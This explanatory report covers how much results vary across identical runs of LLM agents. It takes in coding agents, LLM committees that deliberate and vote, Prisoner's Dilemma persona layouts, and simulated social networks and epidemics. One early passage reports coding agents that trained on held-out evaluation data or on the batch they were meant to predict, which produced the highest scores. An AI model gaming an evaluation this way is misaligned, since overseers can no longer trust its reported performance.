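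On a *SaaS-Bench* task about handling an employee's grievance, Claude Sonnet 4.6 earned 0, 6 and 19 of 28 points in three runs, although the software started in the same state each time. In the best run, the agent completed the personnel records, the expenses and the follow-up tasks, and failed only at setting up an event. This example was hand-picked, but scores also varied more broadly. For four models, keeping the best of three attempts at each task raised the average score by about 8 points.

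In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) collected a much larger sample from one task, in which coding agents tried to improve a program that predicts whether a flight will leave late. They ran each of the six pairings of three agents and two models 52 times, and scored each finished program by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a late flight above an on-time one. The original program scored 0.715. The typical standard deviation between identical runs was 0.0107, while the averages of the six pairings spanned only 0.0095. Random error in the scoring itself was about 0.0005, so almost all of the variation between identical runs came from what the agents did.

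With three runs of each pairing, the weaker one came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. Ranking agents this similar would take dozens of runs or more. Three runs were still enough to get a better program. Rejecting any that broke the rules and choosing the best of the rest on separate test data typically raised the AUC by 0.0081 over a single attempt.

The check for broken rules flagged 10 of the 312 runs, in which the agent trained its program on data reserved for evaluation or used information from the batch of flights it was supposed to predict. Those runs included the seven highest scores, up to 0.829, while the best run that followed the rules reached 0.770. At a violation rate of about 3%, a set of ten runs would have a 72% chance of containing no violation.

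## Committees of language models that diverge from nearly identical starts

In a committee of language models that discuss a question and then vote, each agent reads what the others have written, so a difference in one message can influence every later one. By contrast, when a coding agent attempts 500 separate tasks, one unlucky attempt doesn't affect the next. Developers often expect a committee to be steadier than a single model. Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim (2026), in *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions*, tested whether discussion shrinks or enlarges small differences between runs.

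Each committee has five agents that talk for 20 rounds. The 12 scenarios cover immigration, health care, income support, climate, online speech and AI governance, and in nearly all of them the committee chooses among three policies. The options in the health care scenario are single-payer insurance, a public insurer alongside private plans, and a regulated system with several insurers. In each round, every agent writes an argument and divides its preference among the options, for example 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. After the last round, the agents vote in private and the majority decides.

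### Exact reruns and reworded scenarios

In their first experiment, Shimao and colleagues made repeated runs identical by running the committees on a single GPU, always taking the most probable token and fixing all the seeds. They then prepared 20 versions of each scenario: the original text, ten rephrasings by an AI model and nine that changed only the formatting. They checked by hand that every version kept the same numbers, options and constraints.

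The runs still diverged over the rounds in nearly every scenario, and the final decision often changed with the wording. Decisions were especially fragile in the scenarios on health insurance, basic income, carbon pricing and the ranking of social media posts. An evaluator who reran a committee only on the original text would have seen none of this, because every transcript would have been identical.

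The second experiment used commercial models and kept the text fixed. Shimao and colleagues aimed for 20 runs of each configuration at temperature 0. As with the coding agents, rounding on a shared server can still change a token, and these runs also diverged.

In the immigration scenario, with GPT-4.1-mini as all five agents and a role assigned to each, 9 of the 20 runs ended in a decision other than the most common one. A single run would have had a 45% chance of ending in a minority decision, and two runs would have disagreed at least 52% of the time. Raising the temperature to 0.7 made little difference, with 8 minority decisions in 20 runs. Without roles, the committee reached a majority in the first round, and all 20 runs at temperature 0 ended in the same decision.

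Shimao and colleagues also gave this scenario to the commercial committee in six phrasings. Four led to one option and two to another. But they ran each phrasing only once. Since 9 of 20 runs differed even when the text stayed the same, chance alone could easily produce a four-to-two split. The deterministic experiment is much better evidence that wording matters.

A changed recommendation may be no worse than the original. Shimao and colleagues designed the options to be about equally desirable, so the decisions can't be checked against a correct answer. That design probably also makes decisions easier to change than if one option were clearly better. Even on questions with correct answers, changes can either introduce errors or correct them. In one test in *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (2026), a panel of models debated 200 questions. It lost 6 of its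 152 correct answers and corrected 5 of its 48 wrong ones, so its accuracy fell only from 76.0% to 75.5%.

### From preferences to a doubling time

Shimao and colleagues measure how quickly runs separate in four steps:

1. In each round, average the five agents' preferences. One run might have an average of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and another (0.4, 0.4, 0.2).
2. Calculate the distance between each pair of runs. For these two, it is √(0.1² + 0.1² + 0²), or about 0.14.
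3. Average the distance over all pairs, of which 20 runs form 190. The result for round t is D(t).
4. Take the logarithm of D(t) and fit a straight line to it over rounds 3 to 20. The slope of the line is λ.

For R runs with average preferences pᵢ(t), the third step is

D(t) = 2 / (R(R − 1)) × Σ ‖pᵢ(t) − pⱼ(t)‖,

where the sum covers every pair of runs.

If D(t) grows by a constant percentage each round, it doubles every ln 2 / λ rounds, so a slope of 0.05 means it doubles about every 14 rounds. In the simplified housing market from the section on central banks, each month's deviation was the last month's multiplied by the feedback strength φ. The slope there is λ = ln φ, which is positive when φ is greater than 1.

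The method resembles the calculation of a Lyapunov exponent, which mathematicians use to identify chaos. A Lyapunov exponent describes how extremely small differences grow over a very long time. But the committees talk for only 20 rounds, and the distance between two runs can't exceed √2 because each run's preferences add up to 1. A positive slope also doesn't establish that the growth is exponential. If D(t) rose in a straight line and doubled between rounds 3 and 20, the fitted slope would still be about 0.04. Shimao and colleagues therefore treat λ as an empirical index and don't claim to have proved that the committees are chaotic.

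The slope also leaves out how far apart the runs started. Runs that already differ widely in round 3 have little room to separate further, so they can have a low slope and still reach different decisions. In the immigration scenario, for example, the six phrasings had a slope of 0.030 and split four to two. A committee in which one agent had lost its role had nearly the same slope, 0.0304, but all 20 runs ended in the same decision. An evaluation that reports λ should therefore also report D(t) and the share of runs that reach each decision.

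### Roles and mixed models

In the commercial experiment, Shimao and colleagues varied whether the five agents had roles and whether they all used the same model or a mix of several. The roles are a chair, who guides the group towards consensus, and advocates for welfare, rights, equity and security. The table gives the slopes for the health scenario, with doubling times and total growth calculated from them.

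| Committee | Slope λ | Doubling time | Growth of D(t), rounds 3 to 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, no roles | 0.0221 | 31 rounds | × 1.5 |
| Same model, roles | 0.0541 | 13 rounds | × 2.5 |
| Mixed models, no roles | 0.0947 | 7 rounds | × 5.0 |
| Mixed models, roles | 0.0519 | 13 rounds | × 2.4 |

Roles alone add 0.0320 to the slope, and mixing models alone adds 0.0726. If the effects were additive, a committee with both would have a slope of 0.0221 + 0.0320 + 0.0726, or about 0.127, and D(t) would double every five or six rounds. The measured slope is less than half of that. The two choices interact, since roles raise the slope when the models are the same and lower it when they are mixed. Similarly, lowering the trend-following aptitude in the Sydney model narrowed the ensemble only when some of the financial conditions also changed.

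Each slope is estimated from about 20 runs, and the temperature tests on the immigration scenario give a rough idea of how uncertain those estimates are. With roles, Shimao and colleagues found no trend in the slope across eight temperatures from 0 to 0.7, but the slopes ranged from 0.040 to 0.097, with a standard deviation of 0.018. Without roles, the standard deviation was 0.010. If the slopes in the health scenario are about as noisy, the shortfall from the additive prediction is a little over two standard errors, which is fairly good evidence of an interaction. The increase from adding roles to identical models is only about 1.6 standard errors and could be due to chance.

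The other scenarios also give reason to doubt that roles generally make committees diverge. With identical models at temperature 0, all 12 scenarios had positive slopes both with and without roles, but roles raised the slope in only six. The average slope was 0.037 with roles and 0.025 without. More than half of that difference comes from the immigration scenario, where roles raised the slope from 0.0045 to 0.0838. Roles also raised the slope in that scenario with four other models, by between 0.015 (Claude Sonnet 4.6) and 0.063 (Grok-3), but the smaller increases could be due to chance. A study limited to the immigration scenario and GPT-4.1-mini would have found an effect several times the average over the 12 scenarios.

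In the immigration scenario, the chair accounts for much of the effect. Removing the chair's instructions cut the slope from 0.0838 to 0.0304 and the share of minority decisions from 45% to zero, but it also raised the median time to a majority from 2 rounds to 16. The chair changed its preferred option 2.8 times per run on average, while each of the other four roles did so less than once. An agent that tries to build consensus has to respond to what the others have just said, so it may pass small differences on to the whole group. Removing the chair also had a larger effect than removing any other role in the health scenario, though the effect varied across the five scenarios tested.

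### Independent votes and repeated discussion

A committee may decide differently after a rewording because discussion amplifies the effect of the change, or because the models already answer the two wordings differently. To separate these explanations, Shimao and colleagues had the same deterministic agents judge each version once, without seeing one another's answers. These independent judgments were often less fragile than the decisions after 20 rounds, especially in the scenarios on health insurance, basic income and carbon pricing, though the pattern didn't hold everywhere. Some of the sensitivity to wording is therefore present before discussion, and discussion tends to add to it.

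One theory of why discussion could do this uses the same mathematics as Pólya's urn. *Debate or Vote* (2025) models each agent's belief as a set of weights on the possible answers. Each time the agent hears an answer, that answer's weight increases, like adding a ball to the urn. Suppose an agent has three balls for answer A and two for B, so it answers A with probability 60%. It then hears from a peer with the same probabilities. If the peer says A, the agent's share for A rises to 4/6, or 67%. If the peer says B, it falls to 3/6, or 50%. The expected share is 0.6 × 4/6 + 0.4 × 3/6 = 60%, the same as before.

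In the urn model, debate doesn't change the expected accuracy, but separate debates drift towards different answers. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts this model with another theory, in which agents infer a shared underlying concept from one another's answers and debate can improve on a majority vote. The urn model leaves out the content of the arguments, so a persuasive correct argument has no more effect than a bare answer.

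Discussion also makes the agents more alike, so their errors cancel out less when the committee combines their answers. By the formula for correlated results in the first section, five agents whose errors have an average correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to only about 1.7 independent agents. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) measured this effective number over twelve rounds of debate, on questions where the agents had initially disagreed, and found that it fell. Debate improved accuracy to a limited extent and produced more unanimous wrong answers than letting the agents reflect alone.

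If repeated use of earlier arguments enlarges differences, giving the agents a shorter memory should slow the separation. Shimao and colleagues cut the memory of past arguments from a depth of 15 to 3 in four scenarios, and the slope fell in all four. If the cut had no effect, that would still happen by chance about one time in 16. They also cut the depth to 1 in the immigration and carbon pricing scenarios, and the slope fell in both. Together, the six results are reasonable evidence that memory is one way differences grow, though divergence didn't disappear in every case. A shorter memory might also make the arguments worse, but these experiments can't measure that because the scenarios have no correct answers.

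Other experiments have found that interaction can make results more stable. In *MADIAVE* (2025), models identified product attributes and then debated their answers for one round. For the three stronger models, debate tended to reduce the variation between runs relative to the average score. For the weaker Qwen-2.5-VL-7B, it raised accuracy from 70.7% to 75.8% but also raised the standard deviation from 0.77 to 1.32 points. *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (Lorè and Heydari, 2026) found that short messages in two-player games usually made the average level of cooperation change more smoothly from round to round. That average covers 100 games, though, so individual games could still differ widely. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) found that interaction can either amplify or dampen the effect of a change in wording,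 depending on the model and the change.

Group size may also matter. Flint et al. (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, varied the number of models in a simple coordination game and found that it affected the outcome nonlinearly. Shimao and colleagues used only five-member committees, so their slopes may not apply to committees of three or fifty.

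### When one changed token matters

Two transcripts can differ by as little as one token. Thinking Machines, in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), asked a large Qwen model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the researchers used software that kept the order of the server's calculations fixed, all 1,000 answers were identical.

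Such changes are rare for any one token. In *MarginGate*, Chu, Zhou and Zhang (2026) compared five models' output on batched requests against a fixed reference and found a different token in 0.3% to 1.3% of steps. But a committee produces many tokens. If five agents write 200 tokens each in the first round and each token has an independent 0.3% chance of changing, the chance of at least one change in that round is 95%.

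A language model scores every possible next token, and the changes occur where the two highest scores are nearly equal. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) reports 62 changes in 32,640 steps of a small model, all among the 4.3% of steps where the gap between those scores was smallest.

Shimao and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation*, examined what such a change does to a committee. They again used the health scenario, with five copies of Qwen2.5-7B and no assigned roles. After confirming that they could replay a discussion exactly, they nudged the model's internal state as it chose one token and checked whether the text changed within the next ten tokens. They repeated this with nudges of different sizes and directions, at tokens with low and high margins.

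Nudges changed the text in 604 of 5,120 trials (11.8%) at low-margin tokens and in none of 2,560 trials at high-margin tokens. These trials are less independent than their number implies, because they cover only ten low-margin positions and five high-margin ones, with 512 trials at each. In five further scenarios, the rates were 14.9% at low-margin tokens and 0.2% at high-margin ones, so the contrast doesn't depend on the original positions. Nudges calculated to shrink the margin changed the text in 43% of trials, compared with 2.5% for nudges in the opposite direction.

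Shimao and Khern-am-nuai then let the committee continue from 15 of the changed low-margin texts to the end of the discussion. The transcripts stayed different in all 15 cases, but in 11 of them neither the agents' preferences nor the decision changed. Three of the other four ended in a different final decision. A changed token can therefore reverse a committee's recommendation, though most of the 15 did not.

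Three out of 15 is a poor estimate of how often this happens. Shimao and Khern-am-nuai selected these cases instead of drawing them at random, and even a random sample of 15 would give a 95% confidence interval of about 4% to 48%. The nudges were also artificial, and the largest was as big as the internal state, so they don't reproduce the rounding differences on a real server.

Even if each changed token rarely alters the decision, whole runs could still be unpredictable. If each had a 1% chance of altering it, 50 independent changes would have about a 39% chance of altering it at least once. Nobody has measured the chance per token for natural changes. The study also didn't apply the same nudges to an agent working alone, so it can't show whether a committee magnifies the effect of a changed token more than a single model would over a text of the same length. Shimao and Khern-am-nuai propose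 that comparison as a next step, along with one in which several agents write without seeing one another's messages.

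## Cooperation games and social networks under small changes of wording

Shimao and colleagues ran their commercial committees only once with each phrasing, so chance could explain why the decisions differed. In October 2026, Ye and colleagues published two simulations, a cooperation game between two language models and a social network of 100, with 30 runs of each version. In the game, rewriting a paragraph of instructions as a bullet list cut cooperation between two copies of GPT-5.2 from 98.2% to 23.0%. The study develops an argument that Ye, Cao and colleagues made in May 2026 in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*.

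### One persona in three layouts

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. A player scores more by defecting in any single round, whatever the other player does. But over the ten rounds of this experiment, two players who always cooperate get 30 points each, while two who always defect get 10 each.

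Ye and colleagues gave each model a persona, a short description of the character it should play. The persona described a player who wants to maximise its long-term payoff, studies its opponent for patterns to exploit, and adapts its strategy to gain an advantage. They wrote this description as a paragraph, as a bullet list and as a two-column table. Two copies of the same model then played each other, both with the persona in the same layout. The figures below show how each change of layout affected the share of cooperative choices, in percentage points.

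| Model | Paragraph to list | Paragraph to table | List to table |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | −75.2 | −1.2 | +74.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −77.7 | −14.3 | +63.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −35.7 | −36.0 | −0.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −1.3 | −7.7 | −6.3 |

For GPT-5.2, the percentages correspond to 589 cooperative choices out of 600 with the paragraph and 138 out of 600 with the list. Each player earned 1.48 fewer points a round with the list, although the persona's first goal is to maximise its payoff.

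The paragraph and the list differ slightly in wording as well as layout. For example, the list makes staying "strategic and competitive" a separate instruction. But the list and the table contain the same four phrases, and the table only adds labels such as "Goal" and "Style", so the 74-point difference between them for GPT-5.2 comes almost entirely from layout. Gemini's results were nearly the same for the list and the table, so its drop from the paragraph to the other two formats may come from the wording instead.

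Other changes had smaller effects. Describing the same choices in moral terms, as cooperating fairly or exploiting the other player, raised GPT-5.2's cooperation by 19.3 points but had no significant effect on Claude or Gemini. Presenting earlier rounds differently in the prompt changed GPT-5.2's cooperation by at most 6.2 points.

A larger game gave steadier results. Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, placed 625 agents on a grid, where each played a Prisoner's Dilemma with its neighbours. With Llama 4, results were similar across three personas and when the agents' temperatures varied at random. The choice of model mattered much more, as cooperation differed markedly across nine models. The study shows that a cooperation game can be insensitive to some changes in its agents. It doesn't contradict the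 GPT-5.2 result, because it used different payoffs and didn't compare layouts of one persona.

### Fixed opponents and other models

A change of layout could affect each model's own choices, and the players' responses to each other could then enlarge or reduce that effect. To separate the two, Ye and colleagues also had each model play four simple programs. One always cooperates, one always defects, one chooses at random, and one, called Tit-for-Tat, cooperates first and then copies the model's previous move. They compared the results in three steps:

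1. For each program, measure how much the change of layout alters the model's cooperation rate, and ignore the sign.
2. Average the four results to get S_fixed, the sensitivity against fixed opponents.
3. Measure the same change when two models play each other, S_LLM, and calculate A = S_LLM − S_fixed.

A positive A means amplification, and a negative A means attenuation. The next table gives both sensitivities on a scale from 0 to 1.

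| Model | Paragraph to list: S_fixed | Paragraph to list: S_LLM | Paragraph to table: S_fixed | Paragraph to table: S_LLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.271 | 0.752 | 0.589 | 0.012 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.315 | 0.777 | 0.429 | 0.143 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.070 | 0.357 | 0.074 | 0.360 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.101 | 0.013 | 0.055 | 0.077 |

Changing the paragraph to a list affected GPT-5.2, Claude and Gemini more when models played each other than when they played fixed programs. The reverse was true for DeepSeek. Whether play between models amplifies sensitivity also depends on the change of format. When GPT-5.2 received the table instead of the paragraph, its behaviour changed greatly against the programs but hardly at all against another copy of itself. An evaluator who tested it only against the programs would have concluded that the table mattered more than the list, although the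 list mattered far more when two copies played each other.

This reversal is extreme in the May results. Ye and colleagues reported that GPT-5.2 earned 2.00 more points a round with the table than with the paragraph when it played the program that always cooperates. That is the largest possible gap, because defecting against a cooperator earns 5 points and cooperating earns 3. The model must have defected in every round with the table and cooperated in every round with the paragraph. Yet two copies of the model, both given the table, cooperated with each other 97% of the time.

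Interaction may not be the whole explanation, because the prompts also differ. The prompt describes the opponent as following a fixed, unknown policy when it is a program, and identifies it as a model with the same kind of prompt when it is another model. Those descriptions might lead a model to exploit the program and cooperate with the other model before either player has made a move. Giving the model the same description in both cases would test this.

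Averaging in S_fixed can also make interaction look more important than it is. If the list changed cooperation by 0.75 against Tit-for-Tat and by 0.11 against each of the other programs, S_fixed would be 0.27, close to the figure for GPT-5.2. The effect between two models would then be no larger than the effect against the one program that reciprocates. In addition, both players change layout in the two-model game, while only one does in games against programs. Changing one player's layout at a time would show how much of the effect spreads from one player to the other.

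### What thirty runs of one layout would have shown

A researcher who used only the paragraph layout could have run the GPT-5.2 game 30 times, found cooperation close to 98%, and reported that the models cooperate reliably. Another thousand runs would have made that estimate more precise, but wouldn't have shown that cooperation is 23% with the list. In their May analysis, Ye and colleagues noted that some conditions had no variation between runs, but that isn't evidence that other layouts would give the same answer.

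The list produced much less consistent games. The 95% confidence interval for the 75.2-point difference runs from 62.0 to 88.3, which, with 30 pairs of runs, implies a standard deviation of about 35 points. Most of that variation must come from the runs with the list, because the other runs average 98.2% cooperation and have little room to vary. Such a large spread around an average of 23% suggests that the agents hardly cooperated in many runs with the list but cooperated in most rounds of a few. One run with the list could therefore have led to either conclusion.

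Wiedmann and colleagues split the variance of their agents' scores into variance within configurations and variance between them, and the same split works here. If the paragraph and list layouts count equally, and results barely vary between runs of the paragraph layout, the variance within layouts is about 35² / 2, or 610, and the variance between them is 37.6², or 1,410. Layout then accounts for about 70% of the total variance, and repeated runs of a single layout can't measure that share.

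Running several configurations once each isn't enough either. The drop from paragraph to list is so large that one game with each layout would usually have revealed it. But Gemini's cooperation differed by 13.8 points between two ways of presenting earlier rounds, and that difference couldn't be distinguished from chance even with 30 runs of each.

### A hundred agents on a social network

In the second simulation, Ye and colleagues placed 100 agents on a fixed social network for 15 rounds. Each agent has a short biography and an opinion on AI regulation, from strong opposition to strong support. In each round, an agent has a 30% chance of becoming active. An active agent sees up to five recent posts from its neighbours and chooses whether to post, repost, reply or stay silent. Opinions never change, so the simulation studies who interacts with whom, not whether anyone is persuaded.

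An echo chamber forms when agents interact mostly with others who share their opinion. One measure of this is stance assortativity,

r = (W − E) / (1 − E),

where W is the share of reposts and replies that stay within an opinion group. E is the share expected if agents ignored opinions, given how often each group sends and receives interactions. If W is 0.55 and E is 0.40, r is 0.25. The table shows how much r changed by the end of the simulation.

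| Change | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona in prose instead of a list | −0.194 | −0.002 | −0.035 | −0.023 |
| Chance of being active: 30% to 50% | +0.068 | +0.103 | +0.108 | +0.107 |
| Memory: 2 to 4 rounds | −0.009 | +0.063 | +0.080 | +0.092 |
| Posts shown: 5 to 10 | +0.001 | +0.010 | +0.015 | +0.008 |

Every difference of 0.03 or more is statistically significant, as is Gemini's difference of 0.015. GPT-5.2 reacted most strongly to the persona and not detectably to memory, while Claude and DeepSeek did the opposite. Results from one model would therefore have been misleading about which settings matter for another.

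The wording of the persona barely affected which types of action GPT-5.2's agents chose, but it changed their choice of targets. In matched decisions, agents with the two versions chose the same type of action 99.7% of the time and the same target only 55.1% of the time. Some of the disagreement over targets is due to chance, since two runs with the same persona would also sometimes pick different targets. The prose version raised the share of interactions across opinion groups by 5.15 points, which fits the drop in r. The two versions differ in more than layout, because the prose version states each agent's opinion in words, while the list gives a number and a key.

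The May and October results for GPT-5.2 differ on which settings matter, although both come from 30 runs per condition. In May, Ye and colleagues found that showing ten posts instead of five raised r from 0.247 to 0.277, while the chance of being active had no significant effect. In October, showing more posts had almost no effect, but the chance of being active mattered. The papers use different statistical tests, but that can't explain why the estimated effect of the extra posts fell from 0.030 to 0.001. The October paper describes how it relates to the earlier one but doesn't mention the discrepancy. Some unreported detail may have changed between the two sets of runs, such as the network or the version of the model behind the same name.

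### Prompt changes in simulated epidemics

Williams and Hosseinichimeh (2026) found more stable behaviour, though only under some changes to the prompt. Their paper, *Prompt Sensitivity of Generative Agents*, posted that August, describes a simulated epidemic in a virtual town of 100 people, played by a 2023 version of ChatGPT. Each day, the program gives each agent a prompt with its own symptoms and the town's new infections, and the agent chooses whether to stay at home. Agents who go out meet five others and may catch or spread the virus. The researchers ran each version of the prompt five times and compared how many agents went out at a given level of infection.

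Replacing "knows about" the virus with "is aware of" made no significant difference. Neither did giving all the agents women's names, or naming half of them Jose and half Maria. But replacing "knows about" with "learns about" lowered the share of agents going out by about ten percentage points. At a new infection rate of 2%, the fitted share was 48% with "knows" and 38% with "learns". Telling agents that they already had enough savings raised the share by about nine points, although the researchers had expected it to fall.

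In every version, agents went out less as infections rose. Williams and Hosseinichimeh therefore describe the general response to infections as robust, but acknowledge that prompt changes affect the results. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) reports that 462 decisions by a different model, from DeepSeek, on the original prompt reproduced the flattened epidemic curve and the shift from one wave to several as the virus became less contagious.

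There is little evidence that changes to a prompt are harmless when they preserve its meaning. The tests covered one pair of close synonyms and two sets of names, and five runs could easily miss a small effect. The regressions also treat more than 300 daily observations from ten runs as if they were independent, which exaggerates their precision. None of the tests changed the prompt's layout, which had the largest effect in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

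The epidemic may also be more stable because it corrects itself. If a new wording leads more agents to go out, infections rise and agents become more cautious. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, one defection can provoke another, so an early difference may grow. Nobody has applied the same set of prompt changes to both simulations to test this explanation.

Khaokaew, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *An Infectious Disease Spread Simulation Based on Large Language Model Decision Making*, simulated how many people in Atlanta and San Francisco would report flu symptoms. Reporting rates changed by 25–35% across five prompts that gave the agents different information. With every prompt, agents with higher incomes and more education reported more often. A claim that 65% of people report would therefore depend on the prompt, unlike a claim about which groups report more.

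### Auditing a claim and paying for it

Ye and colleagues propose that researchers test a specific claim, not the simulation as a whole. Their checklist, called TRAILS (Taxonomy for Robustness Audits In LLM Simulations), has 13 dimensions. Eight concern the design, such as the model, the agents' memory, the network and the size of the population. The other five concern presentation, such as layout, wording and the order of instructions. An accompanying audit card sets out the procedure:

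1. State the claim and what would count as preserving it, such as the direction of an effect or its size within a tolerance.
2. For each planned change, decide whether it represents a real social condition or only an implementation choice.
3. Fix the alternatives, models, number of runs and criteria before looking at the results.
4. Report the size and uncertainty of each effect.
5. Call the claim robust, limited in scope, sensitive to implementation, or inconclusive.

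The second step determines how to interpret a large effect. In the May experiments, the share of interactions within opinion groups rose from 46% to 54% when the starting network linked more like-minded agents. Real networks also differ in how often they link like-minded people, so the claim applies only to certain networks. Whether a persona is written as a bullet list or a paragraph doesn't correspond to any difference between real people, so the persona result counts against the claim that GPT-5.2 agents cooperate stably. The October verdict on the echo chamber was inconclusive because changes in its strength didn't show whether it had crossed a specified threshold for being present.

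Because no study can test everything, Ye and colleagues suggest starting with the settings closest to the claimed mechanism, trying a meaningful range of each, and using several model families before generalising. They also ask for less testing when a simulation only explores an idea than when it informs policy. This approach saves money but relies on guessing which settings matter. Few researchers would have guessed that a bullet list could reverse the outcome of a game, and the May paper itself argues that nobody can tell which dimensions matter without testing them.

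The number of model calls depends on how the audit combines the changes. A run of the social network takes about 450 calls (100 agents × 30% × 15 rounds), so 30 runs take 13,500. If the audit keeps a baseline and changes each of the 12 dimensions other than the model once, on its own, it has 13 configurations. These take about 176,000 calls per model, or 702,000 for four models. Williams and Hosseinichimeh paid about $2 in June 2023 for a run with up to 5,000 calls. At that rate the whole audit would cost roughly $280, though prices and the length of answers vary widely between models. The Prisoner's Dilemma needs only 20 calls per run, so the same audit of four models would take about 31,000 calls.

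Changing one setting at a time can miss interactions between settings, as it can in the housing models. Testing every combination of 12 settings with two values each would take 4,096 configurations and about 55 million calls per model. In *The Silicon Society Cookbook*, Bück-Kaeffer, Sarangi and colleagues (2026) instead chose the values of seven settings of a simulated social network at random for each run. They completed 595 runs, and there were 1,024 possible combinations. Each run took 2 to 11 hours on an A100 graphics processor, or 1,190 to 6,545 hours in total.

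This design revealed interactions that a test around one baseline could have missed. Showing agents their own earlier survey answers nearly stopped the loss of consensus among Qwen agents but had no detectable effect on Gemma agents. It also made agents who changed their minds more likely to join the majority in populations of 1,024 or more agents, but not in populations of 64 or 256. Because the design has fewer runs than combinations, it can't measure how much results vary between runs of the same combination. Running each of the 1,024 combinations 30 times would take at least 61,000 hours.

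## A society of fifty agents run ten times from the same start

Ye and colleagues decided which agents in their simulated social network could see one another's posts. In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) instead let 50 agents choose their own contacts, gave them no task, and ran the society ten times from the same start. Most measures of the society as a whole were similar across runs, but about two thirds of the pairs that formed a lasting relationship did so in only one run.

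Few researchers repeat such simulations this carefully, and many don't report how many times they ran them. In *ODD+LLM*, Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026) reviewed 28 published simulations with language-model agents and could not determine the number of runs in 37% of them. In *SOCIOVERSE2*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) list a single run for four of the seven case studies they used to test their simulation platform.

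### Three platforms and no task

Each agent has a fixed persona and a memory that it writes itself. It can post on a public feed, send private messages or join group workspaces. An agent wakes when it receives a notification or after 30 minutes without activity, then chooses whether to read, reply, post, save something to memory or stop. All the agents use the model Qwen3.5-122B at temperature 0.6.

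Alisch and colleagues started every run with the same personas and empty memories, and fixed no random seeds. The runs therefore differ only because the model picks tokens at random, which also changes when agents act. The researchers hosted the model themselves, so no provider could update it between runs. To test the agents' personalities without disturbing a run, they copied each agent at set times and questioned the copy. The ten runs lasted about 700 hours in total, and the comparison of relationships covers 56 hours of each.

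Fifty agents form 1,225 possible pairs. A pair is in contact in a given hour if either agent messages or mentions the other, or reads something the other wrote. Each hour, every pair is in one of four states:

- never in contact so far
- in contact for one to six hours in a row
- in contact for seven or more hours in a row
- silent after earlier contact.

A pair that reaches seven hours of contact is a "sustained dyad". Alisch and colleagues chose seven because the chance of another hour of contact rises with each hour and levels off near 90% at about that point.

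In all ten runs, the agents contacted many others early on and later kept to a few partners. An average run produced 81 lasting pairs, or 6.6% of those possible. In any hour, a pair in its first six hours of contact had a 56.5% chance of falling silent and a 4.2% chance of becoming a lasting pair. Silent pairs resumed contact 1.4% of the time.

### Two baselines for luck

Some pairs will last in several runs by luck. The simpler of two baselines gives every pair the same 6.6% chance in each run. The expected number of pairs that last in at least m of the ten runs is then

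1,225 × P(X ≥ m),

where X is the number of successes in ten independent trials with a 6.6% chance each.

This baseline does not account for how sociable each agent is. Two agents who each keep many partners in every run will often keep each other, even if they choose partners at random. The stricter baseline preserves each agent's number of lasting partners in each run and shuffles who those partners are. *Testing Central Structure for Complex Networks* (2026) describes the basic step, a double-edge swap. If A is paired with B and C with D, the swap pairs A with D and C with B, unless that would duplicate an existing pair or pair an agent with itself. Alisch and colleagues used such swaps to create 400 shuffled versions of each run.

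Comparisons of this kind long predate language models. *Configuring Random Graph Models with Fixed Degree Sequences* (Fosdick, Larremore and colleagues, 2016) describes a 1938 study by Jacob Moreno and Helen Jennings in which 26 girls at a New York training school each named three preferred dining partners. Moreno and Jennings compared the resulting network with seven others that they had randomised by hand, keeping three choices for each girl.

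| Pairs that lasted in at least | Observed | Expected with equal chances | Expected with partners shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 run | 544 | 605 | 549 |
| 2 runs | 174 | 168 | 189 |
| 3 runs | 56 | 30 | 53 |
| 4 runs | 23 | 3.5 | 12.2 |
| 5 runs | 6 | 0.3 | 2.2 |
| 6 runs | 2 | 0.02 | 0.3 |
| 7 runs | 1 | Below 0.01 | 0.05 |

Twenty-three pairs lasted in four or more runs, almost twice as many as expected under the stricter baseline (p < 0.0025). The excess also appears when the minimum contact for a lasting pair is set anywhere from five to ten hours, but not when it is set at four. A pair that lasted in seven runs counts in every row, so the lower rows are not separate confirmations.

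The effect is real but small. The counts in the table imply that any two runs shared 8.8 lasting pairs on average, about 11% of a run's total. They would share 5.3 if all pairs were equally likely, and 7.6 if partners were shuffled. Sociability therefore explains about two thirds of the excess over equal chances, leaving about one shared pair to attribute to something particular about the two agents.

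Alisch and colleagues also tried to predict which pairs would last, scoring each method by its AUC, on which guessing scores 0.5. Predictions based on the similarity of the two personas scored only 0.55. Predictions based mainly on how much the agents exchanged in their first two hours of contact scored 0.75. Pairs whose first messages expressed similar and unusually strong emotions were 1.24 times as likely as average to last, but adding measures of expression to the amount of contact barely improved the predictions. Most of the useful information therefore emerges after a run has begun, so chance events early in the run could determine which pairs last.

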